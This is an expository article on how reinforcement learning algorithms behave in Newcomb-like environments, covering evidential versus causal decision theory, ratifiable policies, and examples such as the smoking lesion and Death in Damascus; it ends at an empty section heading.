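# Reinforcement learning agents in Newcomb-like environments

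## Newcomb's problem and how learning algorithms choose

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Researchers call the program the agent and its surroundings the environment. The standard theory assumes an environment that reacts to what the agent does. Some environments also react to how the agent decides, because another party predicts its choice, runs a copy of it, or has learned its habits, and the reward changes accordingly. Such environments are called Newcomb-like, after Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction that has divided philosophers since 1969. Philosophers debate what a rational agent should do in these environments. Mathematics and experiment can often settle the separate question of what a given learning algorithm will do.

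### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a very good record has already examined the person. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The person knows all this and can no longer change what the boxes contain.

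| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing is that almost everyone who took one box in the past left with a million dollars and almost everyone who took both left with a thousand, so a person who wants money should take one. The argument for two-boxing is that the predictor has already filled the boxes, and the choice cannot change what is in them. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is not, $1,000 instead of nothing. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz adds an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box. She would advise taking both whatever she saw, so one can follow her advice without hearing it. To the objection that one-boxers end up richer,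 two-boxers reply that business-class passengers are on average richer than economy passengers, yet nobody gets rich by buying the more expensive ticket. On this view, one-boxers end up richer because the predictor gave them better options.

Each argument rests on a general theory of rational choice. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a person treats each act as evidence and picks the one with the best expected outcome, given that they do it. With a predictor that is right 95% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = $950,000 and two-boxing 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = $51,000. Under causal decision theory (CDT), a person counts only the effects of an act and holds fixed whatever it cannot cause, which here includes the contents of the opaque box. If c is the person's probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000c and two-boxing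 1,000,000c + 1,000, so two-boxing is better for every c. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) expresses the contrast in statistical notation. An EDT agent maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among those who in fact do a, while a CDT agent maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention made everyone do a.

Professional philosophers remain divided on the problem. A 2020 survey, cited in Wikipedia's *Newcomb's problem*, found 39.0% for two-boxing and 31.2% for one-boxing. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that EDT and CDT give different verdicts once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, and he argues that someone with data on how different groups of people choose could reach such a level in practice. He favors two-boxing in those realistic cases. However, he thinks a near-perfect predictor would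 have to simulate the person's thoughts, so a person deciding what to do could not tell whether they were the original or the simulation. Since the simulation's choice does cause the million to appear, he concludes that a CDT agent would also take one box. This argument relies on a functionalist view of the mind, on which the simulation has experiences of its own.

One can also judge an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses, instead of a single act. According to Paul Weirich's *Causal Decision Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist may grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives, and still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational. The "logical" decision theories described in the Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* go further and evaluate the act by the policy. An agent following them reasons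 as though it were choosing the output of its own decision procedure. That output determines both the forecast and the act, so the agent one-boxes.

EDT and policy-level choice agree on the standard puzzle but can disagree when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the person sees the million. According to Neal, advocates of both EDT and CDT widely consider two-boxing rational in this variant, because the choice no longer gives any evidence about the contents. But if the predictor fills the box only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing a million, only a policy of leaving it behind earns the million.

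### How a reinforcement learner chooses

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes its situation (its state), takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Under a deterministic policy, the agent always takes the same action in the same state, while other policies leave the choice partly to chance. Some randomness is useful during learning, because an agent that never tries an action never finds out what reward it brings. Trying actions that currently look inferior is called exploration.

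Many algorithms learn by estimating action values. The action value q of an action is the expected reward from taking it while the policy stays as it is. Where actions have later consequences, q also counts future rewards, usually with a discount. Q-learning, a widely used method of this kind, keeps a table of estimates Q and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

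Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. When each choice is treated separately, as in a single round of Newcomb's problem, γ is zero and the new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, an old estimate of 8 and a reward of 15 give a new estimate of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 15 = 8.7.

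The agent then needs a way to turn estimates into choices. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate except on a small fraction ε of steps, when it tries something else. A softmax agent gives every action some probability and gives more to actions with higher estimates. A temperature parameter controls how strongly it favours the best. Designers usually lower ε or the temperature over time, so that the agent explores early and later exploits what it has learned.

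Agents of this type are value-based learners. They don't represent their policy separately, because their value estimates define it implicitly (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Policy optimisation methods instead write the policy as a function with adjustable parameters and change those parameters directly to raise expected reward. REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient algorithm, runs whole episodes and updates the parameters using each episode's total reward, without constructing a value function (*Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?*, 2026).

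In an ordinary environment, the choice between the two approaches is mostly a matter of efficiency and convenience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) bases the value-based approach on a "simple idea": if an agent knows the optimal value of every action, it can follow the optimal policy by always taking the action with the highest value. This assumes that an action's reward does not depend on how likely the agent was to take it. Under that assumption, moving probability towards the better action can only help, but the assumption fails in Newcomb's problem.

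### Newcomb's problem as a learning environment

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a formal setting for this failure. The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, a rule for which state comes next, a rule for rewards and a discount factor. Both rules depend only on states and actions. In a Newcomblike decision process, they also depend on the agent's whole policy, so the same action in the same state may yield different rewards for an agent that always takes it and for one that takes it once in a hundred tries.

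Their version of Newcomb's problem has one state, two actions and small round payoffs. The transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. Let p be the probability with which the agent one-boxes. The predictor knows p and fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing then pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so its action value is 10p. Two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and otherwise 5, so its action value is 5 + 10p. The agent one-boxes a fraction p of the time and two-boxes the rest, so the policy as a whole earns

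p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing, p | Value of one-boxing, 10p | Value of two-boxing, 5 + 10p | Policy earns, 5 + 5p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row two-boxing is better than one-boxing by exactly 5, yet the agent that always one-boxes earns twice as much as the agent that always two-boxes. Suppose an agent raises p from 0.5 to 0.6. It forgoes the transparent box in an extra tenth of rounds, which loses it 0.5 on average, but the predictor fills the opaque box in an extra tenth of rounds, which adds 1, so the agent gains 0.5 overall. Filling the opaque box more often raises the values of both actions by the same amount, so this gain cancels when a learner compares them, and the comparison reflects only the loss of the transparent box.

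An optimal policy has the highest expected reward, taking into account how the environment responds to it, and here that is p = 1. A ratifiable policy uses only actions that have the highest action value when the agent follows that policy. Always two-boxing is ratifiable because at p = 0 two-boxing is worth 5 and one-boxing 0. No policy with p above 0 is ratifiable, because it sometimes one-boxes and one-boxing is worth 5 less. The only ratifiable policy therefore earns 5, the lowest expected reward of any policy. Bell and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, if a value-based learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable.

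Before ratifiability was used in machine learning, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced it to deal with Newcomb's problem inside his own evidential theory, as Brian Skyrms recounts in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. For Jeffrey, an act is ratifiable if it is still the best one on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. This requires a distinction between deciding and acting, which is hard to draw for a person but easy for a program, where the policy is the decision and the action drawn from it is the act. A ratifiable policy can also be optimal. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's probabilities and plays a best response, the optimal policy is to mix the three moves equally, and no other policy can be ratifiable.

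The gap between the two kinds of policy depends on the predictor's accuracy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, used a predictor that reads the agent's policy with accuracy α. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, it predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The transparent box held 1 and the opaque box could hold 10. Each unit of p adds 10(2α − 1) to the expected payoff from the opaque box and subtracts 1 from that of the transparent box, so one-boxing is optimal once α exceeds 0.55. With boxes of 5 and 10, the threshold would be 0.75. Their agent, which scores a list of candidate policies and takes the best, switched to one-boxing at 0.55. The agent was given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, however, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic of choosing between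 policies but involves no learning.

### What exactly the predictor predicts

Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who decides by flipping a coin. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* mentions another option, a predictor who can foresee how the coin will land. The difference matters for a learning agent, which randomises constantly in order to explore. A policy predictor knows the agent's action probabilities but not the result of the random draw, while an act predictor foresees the action that is actually drawn. The environment with payoffs 10p and 5 + 10p contains a policy predictor. With a perfect act predictor instead, one-boxing always pays 10 and two-boxing always pays 5.

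Take an agent that one-boxes half the time and records what it gets:

| Agent with p = 0.5 | Policy predictor | Perfect act predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward after one-boxing | 5 | 10 |
| Average reward after two-boxing | 10 | 5 |
| Average reward overall | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The overall earnings are the same for every p, since 10p + 5(1 − p) is again 5 + 5p, but the recorded earnings for the individual actions have swapped. A learner that relies on those records therefore has reason to one-box against the act predictor and two-box against the policy predictor. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can model an act predictor with a fixed accuracy, without the new formalism, because the predictor's response depends only on the action.

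The distinction also matters for EDT. Neal imagines a population in which half the people one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and a predictor who can tell the groups apart perfectly but cannot foresee the random draws that determine their choices. By forecasting one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, the predictor is right 80% of the time. But someone who has settled on the 0.8 policy can be certain that the million is in the box. Their act then gives no further evidence about the contents, so even EDT values two-boxing $1,000 more than one-boxing. If an agent is unsure of its own policy, its act is evidence about that policy and hence about the forecast.

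Some authors have shown that learners end up with the choice that EDT favours, and others that learners end up two-boxing. Both results can be correct, and much of the apparent disagreement depends on what the learner attaches values to. Bell and colleagues note that in earlier work the learner typically attached values to whatever it chose, often the policy itself. In their own setting, the learner chooses a policy but attaches values to actions, and the prediction tracks the policy.

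They consider the policy predictor the more realistic model for AI. A program can act at least pseudo-randomly, while anyone who has its source code may be able to work out or estimate its probabilities. A reader who also had the seed of the random number generator could predict the action itself, and so would be an act predictor. The same distinction applies when software meets a copy of itself. Two copies that share a policy but make their own random draws act as policy predictors of each other. If they also share the random draws, their actions match exactly.

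People can act as the predictor without any access to code. Viewers of a recommendation system consider what it will show them next when they choose what to click. Bell and colleagues' main example is an automated car. Suppose its makers let it pick a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers cannot tell which it is. The trial would probably favour careful driving, because accidents fall by more than travel times rise. Once many careful cars are on the road and other drivers know they are timid, some drivers cut in front of them or refuse them right of way. Journeys get longer, and part of the safety gain disappears. The trial measured action values under one policy, and the makers then deployed another. Most people do not reason carefully about rare crashes, which is one reason Bell and colleagues treat drivers as part of an environment that may respond in any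 way, rather than as rational players in a game.

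## Learners that repeat what has paid, when the act itself is predicted

The simplest learner tracks the average reward that has followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. In repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem with an act predictor that is right 90% of the time, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 in nine rounds out of ten, so its average approaches 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000. Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 when the predictor errs and $1,000 otherwise, an average of 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000, so the learner settles on one-boxing.

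The learner needs some exploration to settle on one-boxing. Suppose it tries each option once and then always takes the one with the better average. There is a 10% chance that the predictor errs on the only one-boxing trial and leaves the box empty. Two-boxing always pays at least $1,000, so its average stays above zero and the learner never one-boxes again. A learner that keeps exploring recovers, because later one-boxing rounds pull one-boxing's average up towards $900,000.

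The habit of repeating actions that were followed by high rewards is often called the law of effect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, showed that an agent applying it to a series of similar Newcomb-like problems ends up acting as EDT recommends. He starts from the problem that decision theories may seem untestable, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a person had chosen differently. An agent can follow the law of effect without any view on what would have happened.

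Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove, since the learner and the theory use the same quantity. EDT ranks an act a by E(U | A = a). The learner averages the payoffs from past cases in which the agent did a, and by the law of large numbers this average approaches the same number. The learner doesn't need a model of the predictor or of how the money got into the box. Oesterheld thought the result worth stating because people often find this description of EDT surprising, and because simple decision rules used in AI work this way. The argument holds only if past problems resemble the present one. If the predictor's accuracy changes halfway through, the average mixes payoffs from two different problems.

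### An experiment with repair robots

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) uses one story to set up both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the story, two oil leaks open on the sea floor, and two maintenance robots that cannot communicate must each decide whether to repair one. If both robots repair, each bears a cost of 2,000, and if neither does, each bears 3,000. If only one repairs, it bears 4,000 and the other bears 1,000.

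In the Newcomb version, a prediction replaces the other robot's choice and matches the learner's act with a fixed probability p. The learner then expects to lose 2,000p + 4,000(1 − p) by repairing and 1,000(1 − p) + 3,000p by not repairing, so repairing is better once p exceeds 0.75. Adding 4,000 to every payoff gives Newcomb's problem with 2,000 in the opaque box and 1,000 in the transparent one. If one vehicle carries a person who would lose 1,000,000 by repairing alone, that person's threshold rises to 0.999.

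Meyer and colleagues ran SARSA, an algorithm similar to Q-learning that updates each estimate using the value of the next action it takes instead of the highest value available. They set the learning rate to 0.1, the discount factor to 0.9 and the exploration rate to 0.1. A second agent kept plain averages of its rewards, and a third calculated the expected utilities for comparison. Each problem ran for 10,000 steps, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

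The SARSA agent never repaired when p was close to zero and always repaired when p was very high. Around 0.75, where both acts cost 2,500 on average, it chose at random. The averaging agent followed the calculated solution more closely. SARSA's constant learning rate of 0.1 is a likely reason for the difference, since it gives recent payouts more weight, while a plain average weights every round equally.

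In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma itself, both learners ended up not repairing when each robot received only its own reward, but they repaired when each received the sum of the two rewards.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that unmodified reinforcement learning reaches the solution with the highest expected utility. Their formula for expected utility makes the probability of each prediction depend on the act, so it is EDT's formula. The result is therefore consistent with Oesterheld's argument. This was likely from the start because, in the Newcomb version, the simulated prediction matched every act the learner took, including random exploratory ones.

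### When the drawn act is evidence

Let h₁ be the share of one-boxing rounds in which the opaque box is full, and h₂ the same share for two-boxing rounds. The learner's average payoffs approach 1,000,000h₁ for one-boxing and 1,000,000h₂ + 1,000 for two-boxing, so one-boxing looks better when h₁ − h₂ exceeds 0.001. This requires the prediction to be correlated with the act, though with these payoffs a very weak correlation is enough. The predictor's overall accuracy does not guarantee this correlation.

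A learner might one-box in 90% of rounds and two-box in the rest to explore. A predictor with the learner's code and the seed of its random number generator can predict every act. With the code alone, it is a policy predictor and can predict only the probability of each act. If it always forecasts one-boxing, the more likely act, it fills the box every round and is right in 90% of them.

| Predictor | Correct forecasts | Average after one-boxing | Average after two-boxing |
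|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees each act, with one error in ten | 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Has the code and the seed | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Has the code but not the seed | 90% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Two of these predictors are equally accurate, but the learner's average payoffs favour one-boxing by $799,000 with the first and two-boxing by $1,000 with the second. The second predictor lacks the seed, so its errors all fall on exploratory rounds, in which the learner collects the money in both boxes. The learner therefore shifts towards two-boxing, even though the predictor will then forecast two-boxing.

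### The smoking lesion

In another standard puzzle, a hidden lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Abstaining is evidence that one doesn't have the lesion, but it doesn't prevent cancer. Philosophers have used such cases against EDT because, on a simple reading, it recommends giving up a harmless pleasure to get that evidence.

The example can use the same numbers as Newcomb's problem. Half of all people have the lesion. All of them get cancer, and nobody else does. Good health is worth $1,000,000 and the pleasure of smoking $1,000. Among people with the lesion, 90% smoke, and among the others 10% do. Nine in ten abstainers are then healthy, so they average $900,000, while smokers average $101,000. A log of these people's choices and outcomes would look exactly like a log of Newcomb rounds against the 90% predictor.

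Now suppose a program decides, for one new person each round, whether that person smokes. It explores using its own random draws, which the lesion does not influence. Half the people have the lesion whichever act the program draws, so abstaining averages $500,000 and smoking $501,000. The program learns to choose smoking, as CDT recommends. EDT recommends the same here, because the program's acts carry no information about the lesion. Randomised drug trials likewise assign treatment by chance so that patients' hidden traits cannot influence who gets it.

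A learner trained only on the log estimates an average payoff of $900,000 for abstaining and $101,000 for smoking because of the correlation in the data, so it abstains. When it chooses for new people, it earns an average of $500,000 a round instead of the $501,000 it would earn by choosing smoking. An online learner would make the same mistake if the lesion could somehow bias its random draws.

According to the "tickle" defence of EDT, a sophisticated person can break the correlation between state and act by examining their own beliefs and desires. Someone who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives them no more. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger studies mathematical models of deliberation that others had used against this defence, and argues that on an adequate understanding of deliberation the defence works for some processes.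 The equivalent for a learner is to add the craving to its state. If everyone with the lesion has the craving and nobody else does, smoking is worth $1,000 more than abstaining in both groups, and even the learner trained on the log chooses it.

*Egan and Agents* turns a similar idea into a test. The agent holds fixed a feature that matters to the outcome and correlates with the act but isn't caused by it. By this test, EDT misleads the agent in Newcomb cases too, since two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains.

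### Logged data and lucky outcomes

The lesion suggests a simple rule: online learning, from one's own acts, is causal, and offline learning, from a log of other agents' acts, is evidential. Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue for something close to this in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*. They compare an athlete who decides whether to shoot at goal with a coach who studies the athlete's record. An injury affects both the decision and the chance of scoring. The athlete knows about the injury and can take it into account, but the coach cannot, and so may misjudge how much the choice to shoot matters. They write that an agent learning online is "transparent to itself" and knows the causes of its own acts, so no hidden factor can influence both its exploratory acts and its rewards.

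Offline learning can work, but it requires that the learner's policy and the policy that produced the data use the same observations. An early phase of training for AlphaGo, the Go program, safely used games between masters because both players see the whole board. A learner that studies human drivers but cannot see the tail lights they respond to may draw the wrong conclusion from their braking. *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (2022) describes how a hidden common cause makes the transitions and rewards in logged data differ from those in the live environment. The agent then learns a policy that is optimal for the log but performs poorly when deployed.

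The online half of the rule fails when the predictor has the seed. The seed is then a hidden common cause, because it determines both the learner's draw and, through the predictor, the contents of the box, and the learner's estimates don't account for it. The learner's averages are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, but an outside intervention that made it take both would add $1,000 and leave the contents unchanged. An online learner estimates E(U | A = a), which equals the causal quantity E(U(a)) when no one else can foresee the learner's draws, as in the environments Schulte and Poupart consider.

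The correlation in a log can also be useful. Suppose a log contains equal numbers of rounds from two agents, one that one-boxes 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. Both faced a predictor that knew their probabilities and predicted the more likely act. One-boxing again averages $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, because an act is evidence of which agent took it. A learner that always one-boxes because of this log will find the million every time, since the same predictor will predict its policy. In the lesion case, a learner that does the same after seeing an identical log loses $1,000 a round. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart from the log, because they differ in whether a new policy changes the hidden cause.

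Some offline methods condition on the reward instead of the act. A Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict which action an agent took, given the total reward that followed. The user then enters a high reward and takes the action the model predicts. Paster (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, points out that this can fail badly in environments that involve chance, because some logged runs with a high reward were merely lucky.

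In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate act predictor, the highest reward in the log is $1,001,000, which only two-boxers whom the predictor misjudged received. A model asked for that reward takes both boxes and earns $101,000 on average. Asked for $1,000,000, it takes one box and averages $900,000. The model two-boxes because it has estimated the probability of an act given a reward, P(A | U), when the choice depends on the probability of a reward given an act, P(U | A), and not because it follows CDT.

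Paster's remedy, ESPER, groups runs into clusters and conditions on each cluster's average reward, which removes the effect of luck. If the clusters matched the two acts, the targets would be $900,000 and $101,000, and requesting the higher one would produce one-boxing. In tests that included the puzzle game 2048 and Connect Four against a partly random opponent, ESPER came significantly closer to the requested reward than simple conditioning did.

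### Is model-free learning evidential?

Commenting on Lukas Finnveden's forum post *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy argued that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing in a repeated Newcomb's problem, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money", but that such algorithms look like CDT. Finnveden replied that he did not see the resemblance, and that model-free reinforcement learning, which estimates values without building a model of the environment, learns the EDT policy in most or all situations.

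Kosoy's reason was that the agent's model contains actions and observations, with causal links from past to present, but no causes of the actions themselves, which the agent simply sets. Such an agent comes to believe that taking one box makes the money appear, which is wrong about the physics but fits every observation. In a model where nothing causes the actions, conditioning on an act and intervening to produce it give the same number, so "EDT" and "CDT applied to the learned model" describe the same behaviour, and the disagreement is mostly about labels.

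A blackmail problem from the same thread shows how that behaviour can lose money. A house may have termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether it does, and who can predict the owner, sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either the house has termites or the owner will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Owners who receive the letter and pay therefore never have termites, while those who refuse always do. A learner that keeps separate averages for rounds with a letter will record an average loss of $1,000 after paying and $1,000,000 after refusing, so it pays. But paying doesn't prevent termites. If 1% of houses have them, an owner who always refuses loses an average of $10,000 a round. One who always pays loses $10,990, because the letters now go to the 99% of houses without termites. The law of effect therefore does worse here than CDT, which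 refuses.

Kosoy's claim about one-boxing also depends on the predictor. She noted that a perfect predictor needs either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits. She thought a policy predictor was the harder case, because an agent can hardly learn from experience that its action probabilities matter.

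## Value-based learners when the environment responds to the policy

Kosoy's doubt applies especially to learners that keep one value per action. They estimate these values from the rewards that one-boxing and two-boxing have produced, which doesn't tell them what a different mixture of the two would have produced. Bell and colleagues worked out which policies such learners can converge to when the environment responds to the policy. Many of their results concern bandits, which are environments with a single state where only the immediate reward counts, but their main theorem also covers environments with many states.

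### Strong and weak ratifiability

Bell and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ratifiability. The strong kind is the one already described, and a policy must meet its condition in every state. A policy is weakly ratifiable if, in each state, the actions it sometimes takes all have the same action value. Actions it never takes are ignored, even if they have far higher values. Every deterministic policy, including always one-boxing, is therefore weakly ratifiable, because it takes only one action in each state.

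Weak ratifiability still restricts policies that mix actions. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, the agent takes action 1 with probability p and action 2 otherwise. The reward is 1 − 100(p − ½)² for action 1 and −100(p − ½)² for action 2, so both rewards fall as p moves away from ½, and action 1's reward is always 1 higher. The policy's expected reward is p − 100(p − ½)², which peaks at about 0.50 when p = 0.505. But no mixed policy is even weakly ratifiable, because the two actions never have the same value. Only the two deterministic policies are weakly ratifiable, and their rewards are −24 and −25.

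### Why a learner that settles must settle on a ratifiable policy

The main theorem is about learners whose action probabilities converge to a limiting policy. This policy is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often if the learner meets two conditions. It must be greedy in the limit, so that the probability of choosing an action with a near-maximal estimate approaches 1. Its values must also be accurate in the limit, so that the estimates Q converge to the true action values q under the limiting policy.

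To prove this, suppose the policy approaches some limit, and under that limit action a is worse than the best action by δ. Since the estimates approach the true values, the estimate for a eventually stays at least δ/2 below the highest estimate. A learner that is greedy in the limit then takes a with probability approaching zero, so a has probability zero in the limiting policy. In Newcomb's problem, suppose a learner's probability of one-boxing approached 0.9. One-boxing would then be worth 9 and two-boxing 14. Once both estimates were within 1 of these values, two-boxing would always have the higher estimate, and the probability of one-boxing would fall towards zero instead of staying near 0.9.

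Bell and colleagues proved that the accuracy condition holds for Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA, a variant that averages over the possible next actions, when the learner keeps its values in a table. The environment's response must be continuous, so a small change in the policy produces only a small change in rewards and transitions. The learner must also try every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Rates of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on qualify because they are large enough in total to correct any early error but shrink fast enough to average out noise. A constant rate of 0.1 does not qualify because its squares add up to infinity. If the learner uses a neural network instead of a table, the theorem still applies as long as the network's estimates converge to the true values.

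An agent can explore forever and still become greedy in the limit. This happens if it explores with probability 1/n on step n, because these probabilities approach zero but their sum is infinite.

### When a ratifiable policy exists

Every continuous environment of this kind has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. The proof holds the environment's response to a policy π fixed, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, and maps π to the set of policies that are optimal in that process. A strongly ratifiable policy is one that belongs to its own set.

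Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a policy if the sets are non-empty and convex and the map has no sudden jumps. The sets are non-empty because every Markov decision process has an optimal policy, and convex because any mixture of optimal actions is also optimal. Continuity rules out jumps because, when a sequence of policies and their best responses both converge, the limit of the best responses is a best response to the limiting policy.

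The puzzle Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976, shows why continuity matters. A person can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen one of the two cities by predicting the person's policy, and the person survives only in the other. Suppose Death goes to the city that the policy favours, and to Damascus if the policy is even. Then only Aleppo is safe, unless the policy favours Aleppo, in which case only Damascus is. No policy is ratifiable, because Death's choice jumps from one city to the other when the probability of fleeing to Aleppo passes one half.

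Bell and colleagues consider it realistic in many cases for the environment to respond continuously to the policy, because an opponent with the agent's source code can always estimate its probabilities by running the code repeatedly. If Death samples an odd number of choices from the policy and follows the majority, his probability of going to Damascus changes smoothly with the policy, and choosing each city with equal probability becomes ratifiable.

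### Four problems

In Newcomb's problem, a learner that keeps exploring can settle only on always two-boxing, which earns half as much as the optimal policy of always one-boxing. Bellman's optimality equation, on which Q-learning's update is based, also fails here. Under that equation, an optimal policy earns exactly the highest action value in each state, but always one-boxing earns 10, while two-boxing has an action value of 15 under that policy.

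The outcome is better in Death in Damascus, where the only strongly ratifiable policy is also optimal. In Bell and colleagues' version, survival is worth 10 and Death goes to Damascus with the same probability p as the agent. Staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − p) and going to Aleppo is worth 10p, so the policy earns 20p(1 − p) on average. The two actions have equal values only at p = ½, so the strongly ratifiable policy chooses each city half the time. It earns 5 on average, while always choosing the same city earns nothing.

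An ε-greedy learner cannot settle on choosing the two cities with equal probability. With an exploration rate of 0.1, it goes to its currently preferred city with probability 0.9 and earns 20 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8. It finds that the other city pays better and switches, but then the first city pays better. As the exploration rate falls, its earnings fall towards zero. Over a long run it may visit the two cities equally often, but Death responds to its current policy, which strongly favours one city at any moment.

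In the asymmetric version, meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. Let x be the probability that the policy chooses Aleppo. Choosing Damascus has an expected payoff of 10x, and choosing Aleppo has an expected payoff of 5x + 10(1 − x) = 10 − 5x. Both equal 6.67 at x = ⅔. The policy's expected payoff is 20x − 15x², which also peaks at x = ⅔, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is again optimal.

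In the coordination game, two players each choose a or b. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. The other player draws its choice from the agent's own policy. If the policy chooses a with probability p, the expected reward is 2p for a and 1 − p for b. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both strongly ratifiable, because each action is the best response to a player who always chooses it. Choosing a with probability ⅓ is also strongly ratifiable, since both actions then have an expected reward of ⅔. These three policies correspond to the game's symmetric Nash equilibria, in which both players use the same strategy and neither gains by deviating alone.

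| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policies | They earn | Optimal policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | always two-box | 5 | 10 |
| Death in Damascus | each city with probability ½ | 5 | 5 |
| Asymmetric version | Aleppo ⅔, Damascus ⅓ | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Coordination game | always a; always b; a with probability ⅓ | 2; 1; 0.67 | 2 |

The mixed policy in the coordination game is the worst policy. The average reward is 2p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at p = ⅓. A learner is unlikely to stay there, because as soon as p rises above ⅓, a becomes the better action and p rises further. If p falls below ⅓, b becomes the better action and p keeps falling. The theorem does not determine which of the two pure policies a learner will reach, so it may end up earning an average of 1 when it could have earned 2.

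Aryal and colleagues report that their agent, which compares whole policies, behaves optimally in the coordination game and in both versions of Death in Damascus. They gave it the payoffs in advance, as in their Newcomb experiment.

### How fast a softmax learner may cool

A softmax learner can mix its actions even at a temperature close to zero if its value estimates are almost equal. In the asymmetric problem, it goes to Aleppo twice as often as to Damascus when the estimate for Aleppo is higher by the temperature times the logarithm of 2, which is about 0.055 at a temperature of 0.08. This difference shrinks with the temperature, so the learner can be greedy in the limit and still keep the ⅔ to ⅓ mixture.

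Bell and colleagues tested how often this happens. They set the temperature on step n to n^(−α), where a larger α means faster cooling, and ran the learner for 5,000 steps. They counted a run as having reached the mixed policy if its final estimate of Aleppo's value was at least 5.5. This threshold separates the two likely outcomes, since Aleppo is worth 6.67 under the mixed policy and 5 to an agent that always goes there. They used 20,000 runs for each α that is a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 runs for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55.

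The learner converged reliably when the cooling was slow enough. The curve of success rates has a kink at α = 0.5, which appeared consistently in the larger number of runs. The paper concludes that the kink is not an artefact, but does not explain its cause.

Fast cooling can fail because one run of bad luck may end exploration. On step 10, the temperature is 0.50 if α = 0.3 and 0.10 if α = 1. Suppose the learner then estimates a reward of 3 for Damascus and 5 for Aleppo. With the slower cooling, it still tries Damascus on about 1.8% of steps and can correct the estimate. With the faster cooling, the chance of trying Damascus is about two in a billion and keeps falling. The learner keeps going to Aleppo for 5, although Damascus would now give a reward of 10. Its policy is weakly ratifiable but not strongly ratifiable. The theorem doesn't apply because the learner's estimate for Damascus never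 becomes accurate.

### Learners that never settle

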